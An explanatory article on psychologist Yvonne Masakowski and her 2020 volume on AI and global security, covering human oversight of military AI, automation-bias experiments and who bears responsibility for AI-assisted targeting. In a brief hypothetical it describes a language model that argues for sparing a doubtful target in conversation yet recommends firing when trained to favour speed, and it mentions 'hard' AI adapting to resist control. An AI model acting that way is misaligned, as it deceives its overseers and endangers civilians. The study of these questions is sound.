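# Yvonne Masakowski on Artificial Intelligence and Global Security

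## Who is Yvonne Masakowski, and how did research on human decisions lead to AI?

Yvonne R. Masakowski is a psychologist who has worked for more than twenty-five years on how people perform when they depend on machines, much of that time for the US Navy. She taught leadership at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where the Navy sends officers for graduate study. She also edited *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020), a collection of eleven chapters on what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to warfare and society. In her own chapter, she argues that the country that leads in AI will dominate the rest, so the United States and its allies must move quickly. She also argues that people must stay in control of what the machines do, because only people understand the context of a decision. These claims are in tension, and her earlier career helps explain why she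 holds the second so firmly.

### From psycholinguistics to the Navy

Masakowski trained as an experimental psychologist, with a bachelor's degree in the subject from Rutgers University, a master's in psycholinguistics (the study of how the mind produces and understands language) from the University of Connecticut, and a doctorate in psychology from the City University of New York. Her biography in the 2020 volume also lists a "Master's Degree in Philosophy" from the City University. The letters after her name there include MPhil, so this may be the Master of Philosophy that American universities award to doctoral students in many subjects on the way to the PhD. The degree is therefore weak evidence of formal training in philosophy, which matters a little because she writes about moral responsibility, though she did study biomedical ethics at Yale.

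By 2007 she was a human factors engineering psychologist at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, the Navy's Rhode Island laboratory for submarine and underwater systems. Her biography also lists two undated posts. She was associate director for human factors at the London office of the Office of Naval Research Global, which connects the Navy with scientists abroad, and science advisor to the Strategic Studies Group, which developed ideas about future naval warfare for the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. She later became an associate professor in the War College's College of Leadership and Ethics. After she retired from that job, the War College made her a research fellow, and she held that position when the AI volume appeared.

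### The ideas she works with

A few concepts from this field recur in the writing on AI, and one scene can illustrate them all. In a dim room aboard a destroyer, a watch team tracks ships and aircraft on screens. An unidentified aircraft is flying towards the ship.

**Human factors** is the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines, with the aim of designing better systems. Suppose operators keep misreading the altitude of aircraft near the end of a long watch. A human factors researcher would check the screen's design before blaming the operators. The altitude may be too far from the aircraft's symbol, or two aircraft may have nearly identical labels.

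**Situational awareness** is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Each part can fail separately. The watch officer may see the aircraft but not realise that it is an airliner, or may realise that but not foresee that its route will take it straight over the ship. Masakowski stretches the term when she writes that networks of sensors, from the sea floor to satellites, have expanded situational awareness. Sensors supply data, but whether anyone becomes more aware depends on what they can understand from it in the time available.

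The **OODA loop** is US Air Force officer John Boyd's four-step model of decisions in combat: observe, orient, decide, act. The watch officer observes the radar track, orients by comparing it with airline routes and recent threats, decides to call the pilot by radio, and acts. The pilot's reply, or silence, starts the loop again. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Masakowski uses the term "decision cycle" and writes that AI has already sped it up for both sides.

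**Human-machine teaming** means dividing a task between people and AI systems. On the destroyer, software might follow several hundred tracks and pick out the few that behave oddly. The officer, who knows an allied exercise is under way nearby, then judges which of those matter.

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each action a system takes, as when an officer authorises each missile launch. With a **human on the loop**, a person supervises and can step in. For example, the Phalanx gun, a last defence against incoming missiles, can find, track and fire at a target by itself in automatic mode while a sailor watches and can stop it. A supervisor with three seconds to react may have no real chance to intervene. The two arrangements therefore offer quite different amounts of protection, but in her preface Masakowski cites both, without distinguishing between them, as reassurance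 that AI will not endanger people for now.

### *Decision Making in Complex Environments*

Masakowski edited *Decision Making in Complex Environments* (Ashgate, March 2007) with Malcolm Cook, who taught military and aerospace human factors at the University of Abertay in Dundee, and Jan Noyes, a psychologist at the University of Bristol. A library record of the original edition lists all three editors, though the British Library's record of a 2017 reissue lists only Noyes and Cook. The book has 458 pages and more than thirty contributions, which focus on military work but also cover business, medicine, government and aviation.

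Engineers automate complex systems to help people with hard mental tasks, yet people still have to supervise those systems in real time and satisfy several constraints at once. The editors therefore asked how experts make urgent decisions when information keeps changing, and which kinds of technical help are useful to them. *Decision Management* (2007), a notice in the flight safety magazine AeroSafety World, contains samples from several chapters that give a fair idea of the answers.

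One chapter dealt with the people who take command at emergencies. The researchers found that effective incident commanders behaved as if they understood the limits of their own minds. They had learned many decision rules from experience, and they mostly recognised which rule fitted the situation. Recognising a rule is fast and holds up well, while analysing a problem is slow and easily disrupted because it relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. This matters for any later proposal to give commanders AI advice, because if experts mostly recognise and seldom calculate, software that presents a ranked list of options may burden the working memory they are trying to spare.

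Another chapter described an experiment on aircraft in holding patterns. Controllers handling simple traffic flows mostly ordered the aircraft by their pattern on the map, while those handling complex flows cared more about altitude and used a vertical view. Controllers therefore needed different information when the problem got harder, and a display that suited the first group could easily have failed the second.

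Two chapters examined data link, which lets controllers and pilots exchange text messages in place of some radio speech. A text stays on the screen, so a controller does not have to remember it and can pay more attention to preventing conflicts between aircraft. For a routine request, such as a planned change of altitude, text could also prevent errors caused by poor radio quality or similar flight numbers. The researchers were more cautious about unusual situations, such as a pilot running low on fuel, when they wrote that the effect of data link "could be more critical". Whether speech or text worked better depended on the circumstances.

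Masakowski expressed a similar view in comments quoted by AeroSafety World. She credited designers with real progress in reducing clutter and presenting information in a way that suits human thinking. But she saw "a need to be aware of the trade-offs" between human decision makers and the automation that supports them, at a time when the amount of information was straining people's attention.

Masakowski takes up both concerns again in 2020. She recommends AI above all for managing the flood of information. On the trade-off, she warns buyers that "you can't buy a pound of AI" and press it like plaster into a crack in the wall. An organisation has to understand its problem before deciding whether AI should form part of a network or just support one person's thinking. This is a good human factors argument, but it comes with much less measurement than the 2007 work, whose contributors watched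 controllers and commanders on the job and reported what they did. In the opening pages of her AI chapter, Masakowski mostly makes forecasts about nations over decades, and she reports no experiment on officers who use AI.

Her chapter "The Impact of Synthetic Virtual Environments on Combat System Design and Operator Performance", in the collection *Computing with Instinct*, appears from its title to belong to the earlier line of work. A synthetic virtual environment is a computer-generated setting where, for instance, a crew could try out a control room before anyone builds it.

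### From operators to officers

At the War College, Masakowski broadened her work from console operators to include commanding officers. Her chapter *Inclusive Leadership and the Dynamics of Multinational Military Operations* (2017) came out of a NATO research effort, and by 2020 she was the US chair of a NATO panel that produced a report on leader development. She later contributed to a NATO report on cognitive warfare, meaning hostile action that exploits how people think to disrupt, influence or change their decisions.

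In the preface to the AI book, Masakowski says it grew out of hours of discussion with her students, colleagues, fellow scientists and engineers. She separately thanks her students in the Ethics and Emerging Military Technology programme, a graduate certificate at the War College in which she supervised dissertations on AI. Those students were serving officers, and she reports that one of their main questions was whether they would face a court martial for ignoring an AI system's recommendation, or for following one that turned out to be wrong. Human factors researchers had long asked when an operator should rely on an automated aid, but her students were asking who would be held responsible for a mistake.

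### The 2020 volume

Emerald published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* on 15 July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and more than two years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. Masakowski mentions the pandemic as a case of governments using AI to model the crisis and monitor people's movements. Fifteen authors wrote the book's eleven chapters, counting the epilogue.

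| Chapter | Author | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yvonne Masakowski | Benefits, costs and risks of AI in society and war |
| 2 | Thomas Choinski | AI as a way to spread innovations faster in a crisis |
| 3 | Timothy Demy | AI and the just war tradition, the Western body of thought on when war may be fought and how it may be conducted |
| 4 | Keith Abney | The ethics of war in space |
| 5 | William Casebeer | Whether to build an "artificial conscience" |
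| 6 | James Peltz and Anita Street | AI and personal privacy |
| 7 | Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Hart | Whether AI shifts moral responsibility in war |
| 8 | John Shook, Tibor Solymosi and James Giordano | Ethical limits on AI in defence and intelligence |
| 9 | Imre Porkoláb | AI and the transformation of NATO |
| 10 | Gina Granados Palmer | Four considerations for a secure future |
| 11 | James Canton | Epilogue on the future of AI |

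The contributors were close to the American defence world. Masakowski, Demy, Shanks Kaurin and Palmer listed the Naval War College as their affiliation, Giordano held a fellowship there, and Choinski worked at the undersea laboratory that had once employed Masakowski. Porkoláb, of the Hungarian Defence Forces, was the only contributor based outside the United States. Several contributors were philosophers from civilian universities, but no contributor listed a post with a humanitarian organisation or an arms control group. Readers looking for advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons will probably need other sources.

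The contributors disagree, sometimes about fundamentals. Casebeer concludes in his chapter summary that it is morally necessary to build machines that can reason about right and wrong, while Shanks Kaurin and Hart conclude in theirs that even the most sophisticated AI can only be an instrument of war. The book therefore does not present a single position, and Masakowski should not be credited with everything in it. According to a disclaimer at the front, the authors and editor are solely responsible for the contents, which do not represent the views of the War College, the Navy or the Defense Department.

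### Reception

Thomas Culora reviewed the book in the spring 2021 issue of Naval War College Review, the War College's own journal. The listing can look like an article he wrote with Masakowski because it gives both their names, but the contents page places it under book reviews, where each entry names the reviewer first and then the book's author or editor. The journal's online entry contains only a citation, so it doesn't show what Culora thought of the book.

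Even a favorable verdict would carry limited weight as outside opinion. Culora was the War College's dean of naval warfare studies, according to the masthead of Naval War College Review's *Autumn 2020 Full Issue* (2020), and Timothy Demy, who wrote the volume's third chapter, was one of the journal's two book review editors at the time.

Searches for Culora's review turn up no other review of the volume, though that is weak evidence that scholars ignored it. A similar collection from the same year, *AI at War*, edited by Sam Tangredi and George Galdorisi for the Naval Institute Press, received at least two reviews. Frank Hoffman (2022) reviewed it in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, and a reviewer in The Naval Review (2021) called it an "excellent collection". Price may partly explain the difference. *AI at War* cost $49.95 for 461 pages, while Emerald charged £77.99 for a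 book whose index begins on page 185.

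## What part does Masakowski think AI should play in military decisions?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future Global Security Environment* (2020), the opening chapter of her volume, Masakowski wants AI to gather and sort information and forecast what an adversary will do next, but she wants a person to make the decision. She also wants decisions to come much faster. It is hard to have both, because working faster leaves people less time to check the AI's output.

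### From the sea floor to the decision

Masakowski begins by predicting that the next world war will be about who controls information rather than who fired the first shot. She expects sensors on the sea floor, on land, on ships, in the air and on satellites to feed AI networks, which will combine the readings and "attempt to make sense of it all". For instance, an underwater microphone might pick up a faint sound from a submarine while the submarine's supply ship leaves port at an odd hour. An analyst could easily miss either clue, but software that compares thousands of records might connect them.

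Masakowski next argues that because staff spend hours sorting information, a commander who has software do it can decide sooner and force the opponent to react. This is Boyd's argument about the OODA loop, with AI doing much of the observing and some of the orienting. Her example is 11 September 2001, when by her count it took about 22 minutes to rally a military response. She argues that commanders today would have less time than that to respond, and far less time to understand what was happening.

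She doesn't say when the 22 minutes began and ended, and the example only partly fits her argument. That morning, air traffic controllers had to recognise a hijacking, and then word had to reach the military through a chain of telephone calls. Better analysis might have helped the controllers recognise the hijacking, but it would have done little to speed up the calls.

Later events have supported her on speed in general, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, a twenty-person Army unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours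 or days.

Masakowski insists on a human in the loop for the last step because people "alone have the ability to understand context". She gives culture and organisational hierarchy as examples of what AI "has yet to master". Software might detect that a militia convoy has left its barracks at night, while an officer who knows the district might remember that the militia escorts pilgrims to a shrine that week.

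The word "yet" makes this a claim about the technology of 2020, and it is out of date. Much military AI at that time labelled images or followed tracks. Today's language models can read an order, explain a local custom or work out who answers to whom in a foreign ministry. They make mistakes, as officers do, but nobody can now assume that they can't understand context. A stronger reason for keeping the officer, which holds even as software improves, is that she may know something nobody gave the system, such as what a village elder told her that morning.

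Her complaint that AI had been "overpromised and underdelivered" is also out of date, at least for targeting. Her advice that buyers should understand their problem before they shop for AI is still good. She should have followed it in parts of her own chapter, where she promises "intuitive" systems that will detect intent and forecast events.

### A race for dominance and a call for shared security

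Masakowski presents this as urgent because rival countries are pursuing AI too. China has declared that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and she thinks it is "well on its way". She cites its spending on facial recognition, population control, manufacturing, and the management of water and minerals. She also describes what Chinese planners call "intelligentization", the building of intelligence into ordinary machines, such as a locomotive that monitors and maintains itself. She says that Russia invests in AI to turn information into a weapon, and that North Korea also has an AI doctrine.

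Much of this evidence concerns governments' stated intentions and spending. It is good evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show that leading in AI brings "global dominance", which Masakowski asserts several times without arguing for it. The competition is real, however. Compton (2026), in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, describes AI and autonomous systems spreading rapidly in both the United States and China, and shifting attention from tanks and aircraft to critical points across whole societies.

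But Masakowski also calls for cooperation, because global security does not rest on any one nation. She thinks countries should share data that they now guard as proprietary and build a common picture of the world, which she calls global situational awareness. She admits that this would take political will.

The two positions are consistent if "global" means "allied". NATO and other democracies would then pool their data to stay ahead of China and Russia, which fits most of Masakowski's examples. But this collective defence would leave the risk between the two camps unchanged. AI speeds up the adversary's decisions too, and Masakowski writes that each advance in AI raises the risk to global security. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to find out whether an alarm is false. An agreement with rivals to slow certain decisions down would address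 this, but her opening pages don't propose one.

### Slower uses of AI

Two other contributors to Masakowski's volume describe uses of AI that allow more time for thought. Thomas Choinski, the engineer from the Navy's undersea laboratory, writes about how new technology spreads in a crisis. According to his chapter summary, the pace depends on capacity, risk, resources, culture, complexity, ethics and emerging situations. AI can search possible solutions for promising ones, reduce the risk of unintended consequences and map ways for an innovation to spread through social networks. He concludes that AI can help people but not replace them, and that success will require a better understanding of how people and machines interact.

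Imre Porkoláb, who directs innovation work for the Hungarian Defence Forces, discusses how NATO as an institution could use AI. In his summary, he argues that NATO's formal planning process, designed for large wars between industrial states, is no longer enough by itself for crises that blur the line between war and peace. He proposes using machine learning for foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. He would also use AI to help NATO learn from its own operations and find gaps between the forces it has and the forces it needs. Finally, he proposes joint research between American and NATO centres.

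If software wrongly shows that NATO is short of transport aircraft, planners have months to notice, and they can ask the air forces concerned. Human supervision is therefore far more credible in this kind of planning than in a ship's control room. Foresight is a harder case because Porkoláb begins from "black swan events", rare shocks that nobody expected, and machine learning works best on things that have happened many times.

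### How much time is left for checking?

In targeting, the number of targets can become too large for a person to check before speed becomes a problem. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a traditional process that finds one hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty in a day. If an officer spent half an hour checking each target, those fifty would take twenty-five hours.

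Shereshevsky, who teaches the law of war at the University of Haifa, also worries that software could greatly increase destruction even if every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Software could remove that limit. He offers this as theory rather than an empirical finding, and he leaves open whether armies that hate each other would hold back even without AI. The argument is still a problem for Masakowski, who treats a faster decision cycle as a gain, because a person in the loop who correctly approves each lawful target would not prevent the added destruction.

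The human check may also come late in the process. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House, describes AI as taking over sensing, targeting and parts of judgement so that people can focus on larger choices. An officer may then approve or reject the target on the screen without seeing those the software passed over.

### The promise that people will supervise

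Masakowski assures readers in her preface that people in and on the loop will keep AI safe for now. She cites one source for this, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), in which Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues studied how many drones one person can manage.

In their first study, five experienced military operators monitored the technical health of simulated drones. With the original display, which showed one drone at a time, checking a drone took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took thirteen minutes on average. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and added warning signals. Operators now noticed most faults within about five seconds, but they were no better or faster at finding the source.

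Across the series of studies, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to fifteen drones but could control the missions of only three. They also warned that heavy automation can make operators complacent. This human factors research is useful for designing supervision, but it did not test whether supervision stops a weapon from harming the wrong people, so the preface relies on it too heavily.

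The same paper describes an experiment by Ruff and colleagues that would have helped Masakowski more. Operators using simulated vehicles to search for targets did better when the software proposed an action and waited for their consent than when it acted unless they objected. The first arrangement is close to having a human in the loop and the second to having a human on the loop, so performance depended on a difference that the preface does not address.

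In autumn 2020, soon after the book came out, Azerbaijan's war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh cast doubt on Masakowski's assurance. In the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, US Army Major John Bolen describes how Azerbaijani commanders marked out zones where drones were allowed to select and attack targets without further human intervention. This doesn't establish how many such attacks took place, but it shows that at least one army was willing to do without a person in the loop.

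Masakowski later changed her forecast. In her 2023 chapter for NATO, she expected AI to remove the human from the loop at times. In another chapter that year, she and her co-author Knox held that situational awareness remains a human endeavour. Both statements can be true, which is worrying because an officer may understand what a system is doing and still have no chance to stop it.

US policy leaves room for this. Kahn and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as a national policy to ensure human oversight of force. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. It also governs weapons, whereas Maven only advises the people who use them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, therefore urge regulators to address advisory software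 as well as autonomous weapons, because its speed and errors can distort human oversight.

Serving officers disagree about how far to use AI in military decisions. Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, wrote about AI in military planning in the autumn 2025 issue of the Journal of Advanced Military Studies. According to the editor's introduction, Gallitelli criticises the rise of AI by defending the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, and suggests ways for people to use AI without being replaced by it. This is close to Masakowski's position in 2020. In the same issue, Jani Liikola and Petteri Blomvall argue that teams of AI agents might transform almost everything about how armed forces make decisions.

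### Do officers trust the machine too much?

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. **Algorithm aversion** is the opposite, a reluctance to use such advice even when it is good. Either can lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

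Earlier research gave reason to worry that people would trust AI too much. In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook's team at UC Merced had people make simulated life-or-death decisions, and a robot then disagreed with them. About two-thirds changed their minds, even though the researchers had warned them that the robot's advice, which was in fact random, could be wrong. However, the participants were not officers, and two experiments published in 2026 suggest the opposite for people with military training.

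Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

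| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated chance when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all AI-advised trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were thus about half as likely to make an error by following the machine. They also changed their answers more often when it had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in development (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

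The last row of the table probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The counts suggest that the researchers recorded a rejection whenever a cadet kept the same answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They also can't prove that West Point's training caused the better results. And the cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey, which is quite different from working on a tired staff in the third week of a war.

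In the other experiment, which came closer to real targeting, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. They published the results as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study.

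This comparison measures whether people favour one adviser over another, so it would not detect an officer who approved every recommendation without scrutiny, whether it came from a person or a machine.

These two experiments give little support to the simple fear that officers will obey whatever a computer recommends, which helps Masakowski's case for keeping people in the loop. Two problems remain. First, Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so supervision may get worse as the software improves. Second, a commander can order staff to trust a system more than its record justifies, and an officer who fears a court martial for ignoring it, as Masakowski's students did, has a reason to comply even without automation bias.

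### Can AI detect hostile intent?

Masakowski's boldest hope is that AI will recognise an adversary's intent before anything bad happens. This would be difficult even with a very accurate detector, because real attacks are rare. The following example, which is not Masakowski's and uses invented numbers, illustrates the difficulty.

Suppose a navy screens vessels near a port, and one in every 10,000 is hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile vessels (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). Among a million vessels:

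- 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,999.
- The navy therefore receives 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are true, or about one in 100.

The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a given vessel is hostile from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That is enough to justify pointing a camera at the vessel, but not firing on it. Even the camera checks would take about 337 hours in total, at two minutes per alarm.

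A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of alarms that are real to roughly half, leaving about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. But this works only if the two checks make their mistakes on different vessels. That might be true if a patrol boat's crew goes out to look, but it probably won't be if an officer studies the same sensor data after seeing the machine's result.

A figure like 99% would also be hard to establish. Nobody can observe intent directly, and a vessel that turned back may have been hostile or just lost, so the developers often wouldn't know whether an alarm had been right. A competent enemy also wouldn't behave like the examples in the training data. Masakowski opens her preface with Sun Tzu's remark that all warfare is based on deception, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to look like a fishing boat.

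## Who is responsible when AI is used in war?

Masakowski's students asked whether an officer could face a court martial for ignoring an AI system's recommendation, or for following a wrong one. Masakowski doesn't answer either question, but writes that they raise serious ethical considerations for military leaders and that policymakers must address them.

An invented case makes the possible answers easier to compare. Software aboard a destroyer marks an approaching motorboat as hostile and recommends firing. The officer on watch has forty seconds to decide. In one version she holds fire and the boat blows up against the hull, killing nine sailors, while in the other she fires and kills six fishermen.

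Existing military law settles part of this. An American officer can face a court martial for disobeying a lawful order or for dereliction of duty, which includes doing a duty carelessly. Software cannot give an order, so she disobeys nobody by holding fire, unless her captain has told the watch to follow the software. If she fires, the recommendation does not excuse her, because she still has a duty to take care over whom she shoots. A court would want to know what she could have checked in forty seconds and what her superiors had told her about the software's record. The law gives less guidance on whether part of the blame could belong to the software or to nobody, and the contributors to Masakowski's volume disagree about this.

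### Old rules and new weapons

Most of them start from the just war tradition, whose rules for conduct in war apply to the officer's case. Chapa (2025) names three: discrimination, proportionality and necessity. Discrimination means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means the harm an attacker expects to cause civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Necessity means using no more force than the aim requires. On the destroyer, the officer has to ask whether the boat is hostile, who else might die if she fires, and whether a warning shot would be enough. Chapa thinks armed forces might be able to meet these demands even with autonomous weapons.

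Timothy Demy, who teaches military ethics at the War College, asks in his chapter summary whether AI is changing the nature of war or only its weapons. Filler's firm answer in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) is that war's speed, reach and technical sophistication are changing, but it remains a violent human endeavour. Artillery and strategic bombing had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and Filler argues that AI accelerates this trend without changing the moral structure that governs it. If so, a court can judge the officer by the standards it would apply to a gunner who relied on a faulty rangefinder.

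In the published abstract of his chapter in Masakowski's volume, Demy raises a more practical difficulty, quoting defence scientists who ask whether a system is desirable if nobody can predict or explain its outputs. Proportionality requires the officer to weigh the harm she expects. That principle is the same as it was a century ago, but she will apply it badly if she has no idea how the software behaves around fishing boats. Demy wants research priorities, guidelines and strong accountability mechanisms, as well as attention to the speed of development.

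Keith Abney, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, expects a bigger change. According to his summary, the ethics of war rests on assumptions about life on Earth, and both the environment of space and robotic fighters with superhuman abilities will force people to rethink it. He is especially concerned with dual-use technologies, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Satellite navigation is one example, because it guides both missiles and ambulances.

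Robots may matter more than space. The officer on the destroyer can argue that her crew would have died if she had waited and the boat had turned out to be hostile. If the ship had carried no crew, waiting would have risked only the ship, and killing people in a boat that might be harmless would be much harder to defend. This example isn't Abney's, and it partly counts against him, because the old principle of necessity, unrevised, leads to the new answer.

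### Should a machine have a conscience?

In her preface, Masakowski asks whether designers should give AI ethical rules that would constrain it and "serve as its conscience" in future conflicts. William Casebeer, a retired Air Force officer who later managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, concludes in his chapter summary that an artificial conscience is possible, and that it is morally required if autonomous systems are to collaborate fully with soldiers.

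Casebeer explained his reasons in the MINDWORKS podcast *The Ethics of AI with William Casebeer and Chad Weiss*. He defines a conscience as the ability to reason about moral judgements and act on them. He expects armed forces to keep adding autonomy because it lets them act faster. Weapons that work at a distance put fewer soldiers at risk and may help them tell combatants from civilians. But distance can also deaden people to suffering, and a complicated system may nudge its operators towards force in ways nobody intended. Casebeer therefore wants a moral "governor" inside the system, even where a person still makes every decision to kill.

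Casebeer would draw its content from three ethical traditions, concerned with the consequences of an act, the character of the person acting, and what people owe each other. In the motorboat case, a governor might compare the likely deaths, assess what a good officer would do, and require a warning first. The three could easily conflict, and Casebeer admits that what morality consists of is "the million dollar question".

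Casebeer acknowledges that many people think only humans can be agents, and replies that the question needs a more exact analysis of what a conscience is. The reply works for a modest kind of conscience, because software that refuses to arm a missile near a hospital applies a moral rule whether or not it is an agent. The claim that software can reason about moral questions has become far easier to defend since 2020, because language models can now discuss a proportionality judgement in detail. But a model might not act on the judgement it gives. It might explain well in conversation why an officer should spare a boat whose status is doubtful, and still recommend firing during a task in which its developers had rewarded speed.

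The moral requirement is weaker than it sounds because it applies only if a navy wants AI as a full teammate. A navy that uses AI only to sort sensor data is exempt. An artificial conscience could also make things worse for Masakowski's students. An officer who rejects a target recommendation is only disagreeing with a sensor, but she may look reckless to a court if she overrules something the Navy calls a conscience, even if the system's moral judgement is no better than hers.

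### Swords, chariots and software

Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a military ethicist at the War College, and Casey Hart, a philosopher who worked for an AI company, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Reasoning* (2020) that AI can only be an instrument. They complain that people personify machines with phrases like "make decisions" and "choose targets".

They argue, first, that present AI doesn't meet the requirements for moral agency, and that there is strong reason to think this won't change soon. They don't list the requirements in their summary, but "moral agent" usually means a being that can act for reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Second, they argue that AI lies on a continuum with swords and chariots, which are clearly not agents.

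The continuum argument is weak by itself. A newborn can't be blamed for anything and a forty-year-old can, although no single birthday marks the change. Small steps from a sword to a drone therefore can't show that the drone, or whatever comes after it, is the same kind of thing as the sword. The conclusion has to rest on the requirements for agency.

*AI and the future of IR*, a later article on international relations, supports the argument from those requirements. According to the article, machines still lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, which is roughly the ability to reflect on one's own aims. It also treats formal organisations as moral agents, which is useful for the students because the officer doesn't necessarily take all the blame if the software is only an instrument. If the Navy bought a system that it knew to be unreliable around small boats, the Navy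 is also at fault.

Shanks Kaurin and Hart's forecast has held up less well than their conclusion. AI agents now plan long tasks, choose the steps, and revise a plan when someone objects to it, which looks much more like acting for reasons than anything a chariot does. It is less clear that anything has changed about being held responsible. A court martial can imprison an officer, and she can understand why. Engineers can retrain or delete software, but they do the same to any faulty product.

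On this view, the recommendation to fire is evidence, like a radar reading. The officer who held fire did wrong only if she had no good reason to doubt the recommendation. The blame for the fishermen's deaths falls on some combination of the officer, the captain who set the rules for the watch, and the people who tested and supplied the software.

### When software does what nobody programmed

John Shook and Tibor Solymosi, both philosophers, and James Giordano, then a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, describe a case in which this division of blame might fail. In their summary for Masakowski's volume, they set out a continuum from "soft" AI, which people program and control, to "hard" AI, which goes beyond its initial programming and develops traits of its own. Soft AI keeps the "fingerprint of responsibility" of its builder and operator, but hard AI can break this link to people,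 perhaps because it has adapted in reaction to their attempts to control it.

If the software marked the boat as hostile because a programmer had set a speed threshold too low, investigators could find the threshold and then the programmer. But suppose that, after months at sea, the software had learned to associate hostility with a pattern in the radar returns that nobody chose or can now identify. The three expect courts to look for whoever most probably had custody of the feature that caused the harm, and in the second case they might find no one.

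In the abstract of their chapter, also in Masakowski's volume, they distinguish finding fault with an autonomous system after a misdeed from holding it morally responsible. They still think that developers can program a measure of responsibility into such systems, and they propose a "Cooperating System" that would let AI take part in the shared ethos of a military organisation. The proposal is close to Casebeer's artificial conscience but puts more weight on the group's norms.

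Bellaby gives a good reply in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, arguing that the complexity of machine learning makes weapons seem to make their own decisions, which creates an illusion that their operators are shielded from responsibility. The law of dangerous animals suggests how to assign responsibility despite the broken chain. Someone who keeps a tiger is usually liable for the injuries it causes, even though nobody programmed its behavior, because they chose to keep it. Similarly, a navy that deploys software it can't predict is responsible for deploying it.

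This works well for compensation but less well for a court martial, because criminal guilt normally requires personal fault, and there may be none if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. The fishermen's families could then have a valid claim against the state even though no one deserved prison. Shook and his co-authors have found a real gap, but it is narrower than a complete break in responsibility.

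Later AI has also blurred the distinction between hard and soft AI. Developers train today's language models on huge amounts of data and don't write out the behaviour line by line, so a system that only gives advice can have traits nobody intended. Such a system resembles hard AI in how it was made, though it has only the powers of soft AI. Its behaviour can become difficult to trace to human choices long before anyone gives a machine permission to fire.

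Giordano has since put more weight on human responsibility. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that having some autonomous functions does not make a system autonomous as a whole. They would give systems more freedom to sort intelligence but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. They write that responsibility "persists at every level". Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission and its ethical limits, and supervisors in the field could halt the system. An archive would record the system's actions and its operators' inputs.

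That archive would help the officer more than anything else in this debate, because it could show a court what was on her screen and for how long. But Annett and Giordano describe how a command system ought to work. They write that the chain of accountability must operate without failure during an engagement and without ambiguity afterwards, and few real organisations manage that. They accept that human approval will take time and argue that the delay allows better discernment, but it may not when the officer has only forty seconds. Their claim that only humans can assess proportionality also needs more argument now than it would have in 2020.

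Shanks Kaurin and Hart cite Casebeer with approval and want developers to build moral limits into the software. So one can accept a modest version of the artificial conscience he proposes and still hold, as they do, that only people and their institutions bear the blame. The dispute is over whether a machine with such limits would be a teammate in any moral sense.

Gina Granados Palmer draws on the earlier chapters to reach four considerations for a secure future, but she doesn't name them in her chapter summary. She writes there that AI continues a centuries-old effort to use science for humanity's benefit, with great promise but also the possibility of conflict and disorder.

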